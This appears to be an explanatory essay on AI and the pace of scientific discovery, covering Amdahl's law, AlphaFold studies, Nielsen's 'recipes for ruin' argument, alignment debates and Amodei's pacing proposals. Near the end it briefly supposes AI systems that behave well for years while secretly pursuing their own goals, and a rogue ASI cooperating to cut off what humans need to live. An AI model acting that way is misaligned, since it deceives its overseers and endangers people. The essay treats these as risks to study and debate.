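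Here is an invented illustration. Suppose that a prototype takes 120 hours of coding and 30 hours of design thinking, so the whole cycle takes 150 hours. If AI cuts the coding to 3 hours, coding becomes 40 times faster. But the cycle still takes 33 hours, so it is only about 4.5 times faster (150 / 33). Even if coding took no time at all, the cycle would only be 5 times faster. In general, if a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

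1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. In the example, coding makes up 80% of the work (p = 0.8) and becomes 40 times faster (s = 40). The real gain may be smaller, because Nielsen's friends used to think up ideas while they were coding. If all 30 hours of design had overlapped with the coding, the old cycle would have taken 120 hours and the speed-up would be 3.6 times.

Blekhman applies the same law to biomedical research. If reading the literature and generating hypotheses take up 5% of a project, then doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. Most of the time goes on other things, such as waiting 12 to 18 months for a grant, recruiting patients and breeding mice. Capable, a San Francisco startup, says it can go from AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. To do this, it built its own facility for animal experiments, got protocols approved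 in advance and kept vets on standby.

But the 5% is an assumption, and Amdahl's law treats the list of tasks as fixed. An AI system that chose better experiments could save months that researchers now spend on failed ones. When questions take less effort to investigate, people also change which ones they pursue. Nielsen told the podcaster Sina in *Michael Nielsen on being a wise optimist about science and technology* (2025) that he now sends an AI research tool many questions he would once have let go, and gets a report back in ten minutes.

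### Keeping rival theories alive

Some people expect AI to advance quickly in science for the same reason it has in programming. Software tests show at once whether a program works, and experiments might do the same for theories. Patel doubts this, because many theories can fit any given experiment.

Nielsen gave the example of two planets, Uranus and Mercury. In the 19th century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was not quite where Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier calculated that an unknown planet could be pulling on it, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune. Mercury's orbit was turning 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century more than Newton's theory predicted, so astronomers looked for another planet, which they called Vulcan. Vulcan didn't exist, and general relativity later explained the extra turning.

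The same response was right for Uranus and wrong for Mercury, and Nielsen says nobody could have known this in advance. Scientists had to pursue both ideas, and he thinks science needs to support this kind of diversity for a long time. This takes a lot of resources, because most anomalies turn out to be dull. In the 1990s, for example, some people noticed that the Pioneer spacecraft were slightly off course. This could have meant that general relativity was wrong, but the accepted explanation is that the spacecraft give off slightly more heat in one direction.

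Patel added that confirmation can come very late. In the 3rd century BC, Aristarchus proposed that the Earth goes around the Sun. Critics objected that the stars should then appear to shift over the year, as nearby trees shift against distant hills when one walks past. The stars are so far away that nobody measured this shift, called stellar parallax, until 1838. Patel calls this a 2,000-year verification loop, which is a little unfair because James Bradley had found other evidence of the Earth's motion in the 1720s. Most astronomers had accepted the Sun-centred system even before that.

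In Patel's other example, measurements counted against a good idea for decades. In 1815 the chemist William Prout suggested that all atoms were made of hydrogen, because the weights of most elements seemed to be whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. But chlorine seemed to weigh 35.5 times as much as hydrogen, and more careful measurement gave 35.46, which didn't even fit a simple fraction. Scientists took about 85 years to understand that chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of different weights that chemical reactions can't separate.

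An AI system trained to agree with the latest measurements might have abandoned Prout's idea. Patel suggests having many AI researchers start from different biases and keeping all their research programmes going. Giving them different biases would probably take deliberate effort, because copies of the same model are likely to have the same ones.

### Diminishing returns

In *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, a 2018 *Atlantic* article, Nielsen and Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison argued that science "has slowed enormously per dollar or hour spent". They asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own fields and say which was more important. For physics, 93 physicists from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs, according to an extract on the blog Nanopolitan (2018).

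In *Science is getting harder*, Clancy reports that the physicists preferred discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s, the years of the quantum revolution, and rated later decades lower. In chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the century were rated higher than those from the first, but there was no clear trend within the second half. Clancy points out that the number of scientists and papers rose substantially between 1950 and 1980, so one would expect the best discoveries to have improved. A weakness of the survey is that older discoveries have had longer to prove their importance.

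In 2026 Patel put similar evidence to Nielsen, citing work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others. As Patel remembered it, they found that the semiconductor industry needed 9% more researchers every year to keep up its usual rate of progress, which means doubling the number of researchers about every eight years.

Nielsen replied that such studies each follow one narrow measure and miss new kinds of progress. He compared science to a dessert buffet at a wedding. Guests take the best desserts first, so the choice gets worse unless someone keeps bringing out new ones. Computer science, for example, grew out of obscure questions in logic and the philosophy of mathematics, and suddenly offered important discoveries that were easy to make. In a new field, a 21-year-old can make a breakthrough without first spending 25 years learning what everyone else has done. Nielsen still thinks there are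 some diminishing returns but doubts they are inevitable. Better institutions have sped up science before, and he expects AI to help at some level.

New fields clearly make easy progress possible again, but it is less clear that they appear often enough. Clancy describes a study by Staša Milojević that counts the different topics in the titles of scientific papers, using samples of the same size for each year. The number generally rose through most of the 20th century, but since the 1970s the growth has gradually stopped and reversed slightly. Titles are only a rough guide to new fields, but one would expect the number to keep growing if new fields were appearing faster than before.

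### What has happened to research so far

AlphaFold has been available since 2021. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a study for the Innovation Growth Lab, used data on 5 million publications, clinical articles, patents and protein structures to compare researchers whose work built on AlphaFold, judging by citations, with similar researchers in structural biology, selected by matching. Those who built on AlphaFold submitted experimental protein structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher. But individual researchers published only 2.5% more papers, and laboratories 5.1% more, a result that was only marginally significant. The study can't rule out that more productive researchers were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, and citations are an imperfect measure of who used it.

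In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that the rate at which the field determines protein structures by experiment has hardly changed. The two results are compatible if the busiest laboratories were the ones that adopted AlphaFold. Hill and Stein also found that basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. They found no evidence so far that early-stage drug development was targeting these newly predicted proteins. So AlphaFold seems to have changed what biologists study more than how fast they work.

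There is some evidence that AI narrows research in science as a whole. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. It identified about 311,000, or 0.75%. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers, received 4.84 times more citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier than those who did not.

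To measure how much ground the papers covered, they turned each one into a list of 768 numbers, p, so that papers on similar subjects had similar lists. They then took samples of papers, calculated the average list c for each sample, and measured the distance from c to the paper furthest from it:

breadth = max ‖p − c‖.

Papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers by this measure. A single unusual paper can determine the maximum, but AI papers were also spread less evenly across topics. Papers citing the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper.

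Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data also predates large language models, and Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* notes that the study was not designed to detect the use of these models. The article's author expects language models to make the narrowing worse, because they are good at reproducing established kinds of paper.

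AlphaFold drew biologists towards less-studied proteins, but this need not conflict with the narrowing. Hao and colleagues found that scientists mostly use AI where data is plentiful, and protein science already had its archive. They recommend building AI systems that help scientists collect new kinds of data as well as analyse what they already have.

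## Why faster discovery worries Nielsen

Nielsen has spent much of his career trying to speed up science. In the 2023 notes where he described the three barriers to discovery, he wondered whether he had "been playing on the wrong team", and answered in a footnote, "Right now, I think not". He thought society could adapt to much faster change than it has seen so far, but probably not to as much change as an ASI would make possible.

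Nielsen's doubt had been growing for years. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes a personal crisis in which he considered changing careers, becoming an anti-AI activist and taking his book on neural networks offline.

Nielsen argues that a deep understanding of nature gives people the power to do harm as well as good. An ASI would speed up understanding, at least where the three barriers allow, so harmful capabilities would arrive faster too. Defences against them often depend on laws, treaties and other institutions, which would not speed up by the same amount.

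### Knowledge with two uses

Nielsen says deep understanding is intrinsically dual use, meaning it can do both good and harm. His main historical example is quantum mechanics, which helped lead to semiconductors, new materials and much of molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. He doubts that anyone could have had the benefits without the weapons.

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen starts with Castle Bravo, an American test of a thermonuclear bomb on Bikini Atoll in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of two lithium isotopes in the bomb, would do nothing, but it turned into tritium, a fuel for fusion, far faster than they expected. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and caused a disputed number of deaths. In 1946 physicists had investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could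 set fire to the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. They concluded that it could not, and Nielsen is glad that this calculation, unlike the one for Castle Bravo, was right.

Castle Bravo shows that outstanding scientists can miss a deadly possibility in materials they chose themselves. It is weaker evidence that understanding is dangerous, because the designers' mistake came from knowing too little about lithium-7. With a better theory of it, they would have predicted the larger explosion and could have cleared a wider area.

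AI for designing viruses fits the dual-use argument better. Doctors already use modified viruses to deliver gene therapies and to treat some cancers. Many research groups now want AI models that could design viruses nearly from scratch, as AlphaFold's successors are beginning to do for proteins. Some experts told Nielsen they were sceptical, while others were convinced it would work. If it does, the benefits could be large, but a model that can make a virus safer for patients also contains a good deal of information about what makes one dangerous. Nielsen cut the specific examples from the published version of his talk because he saw no good reason to collect them in public. Safeguards in openly released models offer little protection because people can retrain the models to remove them.

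Nielsen admits that his argument about biology is a rule of thumb. He thinks it is an empirical question whether deeper understanding does more good than harm in our universe. So far, he says, the benefits of technology have mostly been worth the damage. To conclude that faster discovery threatens humanity's survival, he needs a further claim about what remains to be discovered.

### Recipes for ruin

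That claim concerns what Nielsen calls recipes for ruin, cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity or kill most people. Nobody knows of one today. The idea is close to the Vulnerable World Hypothesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2019. The hypothesis, which Nielsen (2023) quotes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom means a world like the present one, with limited policing, limited global governance and people with many different motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer badly themselves. His hypothesis is broader than Nielsen's idea because it also covers technologies that are expensive and difficult to build.

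Nielsen uses an imaginary planet to show how something cheap could do so much damage, even though many people feel that it couldn't. The planet's air is carbon dioxide, and its sand is made of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so an intense spark and a little added oxygen could start a fire that spread across the sand and consumed everything in its path. The inhabitants would find this absurd until they understood the chemistry, and after that any of them could start such a fire. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, and the example shows only that a vulnerable world is conceivable.

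Whether Earth is such a world is mostly a matter of intuition. Nielsen finds that scientists with a broad view of the history of technology often think recipes for ruin are plausible, because they know how unlikely fire or nuclear chain reactions would once have seemed. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. In Nielsen's experience, economists tend to be less worried. He thinks each group's intuitions come from its training and that neither can prove its case.

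In the 2023 notes, Nielsen lists four things that people might hope for:

- recipes for ruin do not exist;
- if they exist, ASIs cannot develop them;
- if ASIs can, guardrails stop people from learning them;
- if the guardrails fail, nobody has both the will and the ability to use them.

Nielsen strongly doubts all four hopes. But any one of them would be enough to prevent disaster, so he can doubt each one without expecting it. If each hope independently had a 50% chance of holding, the chance of all four failing would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each had only a 20% chance, it would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Nielsen gives no such figures. He thinks "probability of doom" is a misleading concept, because the outcome depends on what people choose to do.

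Guardrails look like the weakest hope, because one company's restrictions don't bind anyone else. Armed forces and other companies would have reasons to build systems without them. Nielsen cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, as evidence that someone might use a recipe. Some of its leaders tried to bring about an apocalypse and killed dozens of people, but they lacked the skill to achieve their aim. Nielsen fears that an ASI would supply that skill.

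Someone who knows how to build a weapon still needs the materials. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, thought a crude atomic bomb would be alarmingly simple to make. Nobody outside a government is known to have made one, probably because governments control the fissile material. Similar controls could stop many dangerous technologies even after the knowledge has spread. They would not stop a technology that needed only common materials, which is the case Nielsen worries about most.

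### The ozone layer and the timing problem

Institutions have dealt with serious technological threats before, and Nielsen counts this among humanity's greatest achievements. One of his examples is the ozone layer. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs. This removed a visible danger, but in 1974 chemists warned of one that customers couldn't see, which was that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to phase them out. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, supported the change, partly because it had started looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier.

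Even in a favourable case, 13 years passed between the warning and the treaty. The pace of discovery matters because, if threats arrive at a steady rate, the average number still unresolved equals the time it takes to resolve one divided by the time between new ones.

| New threat every | Time to resolve each | Unresolved on average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 13 years | 0.65 |
| 2 years | 13 years | 6.5 |
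| 2 years | 1.3 years | 0.65 |

With a new threat every two years, governments would face six or seven at once. Each might then take longer to address, because the same experts and diplomats would have to work on several. Ozone damage also built up slowly, which gave people time to act. Some threats might leave less than 13 years, or even less than one.

The last row shows the optimists' case, in which defence speeds up as much as discovery. ASI could help design treatments, detect outbreaks and find substitutes for dangerous products. Nielsen mentions proposals for wearable devices that would detect biological threats and respond in real time, and for making buildings much safer against infection. Institutions can also improve. In a June 2025 postscript to *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen 2025), he imagines telling people in 5000 BC that individuals would one day have 1,000 times as much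 destructive power. They would have expected widespread destruction, but their descendants developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers.

Nielsen replies that nothing guarantees that defence will keep up. Starting a fire is much easier than protecting a country from fire. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion. ASI would also speed up some parts of a defence more than others. Suppose, again as an illustration, that research took 3 of the 13 years in the ozone case and politics took the other 10. If research became ten times faster, the whole response would still take 10.3 years. With a new threat every two years, an average of about five threats would be unresolved at any time.

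Politics could speed up, because people act faster when they are frightened. Nielsen says that the worse humanity expects a threat to be, the better it responds. But this depends on people agreeing about the threat, and experts disagree sharply about the danger from ASI.

### Whether alignment helps

Most people who worry about ASI fear that it will escape human control, so many of them work on alignment, the technical effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Nielsen thinks this work mostly speeds up AI without removing the danger. Microsoft's chatbot Tay failed publicly in 2016 after users quickly taught it to produce racist slurs. Developers later made chatbots far more polite with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. This helped ChatGPT succeed, and its success helped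 start a race towards ASI. Nielsen calls such work market-supplied safety because companies pay for it to meet customer demand. But an ASI that perfectly obeyed its owner would still give that owner enormous power, and other people could use the same techniques to build systems with different limits or none.

Nielsen would rather see people work on the safety that markets don't supply, including better governance, a pause or slowdown in AI, and defensive technology. He has also suggested taxing AI companies for the dangers they create, like a carbon tax. And he wants "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while protecting people's rights through its technical design rather than trust in the authorities. For example, a company that makes DNA to order could screen encrypted orders for dangerous sequences without reading the rest. He contrasts this with an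 extreme system that Bostrom describes, in which everyone wears a monitoring tag. Nielsen admits that nobody yet knows how to build provably beneficial surveillance. Screening also works best against dangers people have already identified, whereas he is most worried about ones nobody suspects.

In 2023 Nielsen was torn about alignment work, because people learn more from working on real systems than from abstract argument. By June 2025 he believed that many people doing this work at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction or something similar more likely, though he desperately hoped he was wrong.

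Paul Christiano, who developed RLHF from the mid-2010s, defended his work in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Nielsen called the essay thoughtful but unconvincing, and said that Christiano only partly acknowledged how much his work would hasten ASI. Christiano has some defence, however, in Nielsen's own view that companies will always pay for the kind of alignment that sells products. If that is right, they would probably have made chatbots presentable without him, and one more researcher would add little to either safety or the acceleration.

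Markets don't supply every kind of alignment. Nielsen says they work well when customers see the harm at once and badly when it is hidden or delayed. Customers notice when a chatbot is rude, but they might not notice if a system behaves well for years while pursuing its own goals. By his test, research on detecting such a system is largely non-market safety, even if an AI company does it. He allows for exceptions by calling alignment only "mostly" market-supplied.

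One commenter on a forum that reposted Nielsen's 2025 talk objected that developers could align an ASI to a principle such as not creating technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. The commenter noted that people had conceived of a nuclear chain reaction before they discovered fission, so an ASI should be able to foresee dangers too. Foresight can fail, as it did with Castle Bravo, though an ASI might have noticed what the designers missed. A bigger difficulty is that every ASI would have to follow the principle, including those built by people who reject it.

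That difficulty would disappear if a single ASI dominated the rest. Another commenter argued that defensive technologies protect people only temporarily, while an aligned ASI could do so permanently because it would be more reliable than human institutions. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and Nielsen's colleague at Astera, similarly argued that alignment really is the goal in a world with one dominant ASI. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal, and that the market will probably supply it well. His reply is hard to accept for a system that nobody could correct after a mistake. But a dominant ASI would also create an extreme concentration of power, and someone would have to decide what it was aligned with.

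The person who proposed the principle also pointed out that an ASI could kill everyone without inventing anything. If people put AI in charge of ordinary robots and much of their infrastructure, the systems could one day cooperate to cut off what humans need to live. Nielsen treats a rogue ASI as one more recipe for ruin. He concedes in the postscript that this is a simplification, because the first ASI will probably be extremely expensive, though he expects cheaper ones to follow. The objection that an ASI needs no new inventions weakens his claim that control is not the fundamental issue, though it does not refute his warning about human misuse. In this scenario, successful alignment would help, while better defences against new technologies would not.

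### Amodei's plan to pace AI

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that Nielsen criticises, but he has come to share part of the worry about timing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares AI to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* and political institutions to Treebeard, a tree-like being who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he calls for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

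*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed legislation for the companies building the most advanced AI. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, which Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

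Like Nielsen, Amodei says the probability of an AI disaster depends on what people do, rather than being fixed. Legal limits on training are also a form of non-market safety. But Amodei puts more weight on the developers. He writes that whether people can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the developers' safeguards and how they test them. Nielsen thinks safety depends on the surrounding world as well as the system. He compares aligning an AI to trying to make matches that can't start dangerous fires, when fire-resistant buildings, alarms and fire brigades are what protect people.

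Nielsen suggests judging safety work by whether it makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society. Government power to block training would pass this test if officials had enough expertise of their own to use it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. A wait of 60 to 90 days would give evaluators more time to test a model, but it is far shorter than the 13 years it took to get a treaty on ozone.
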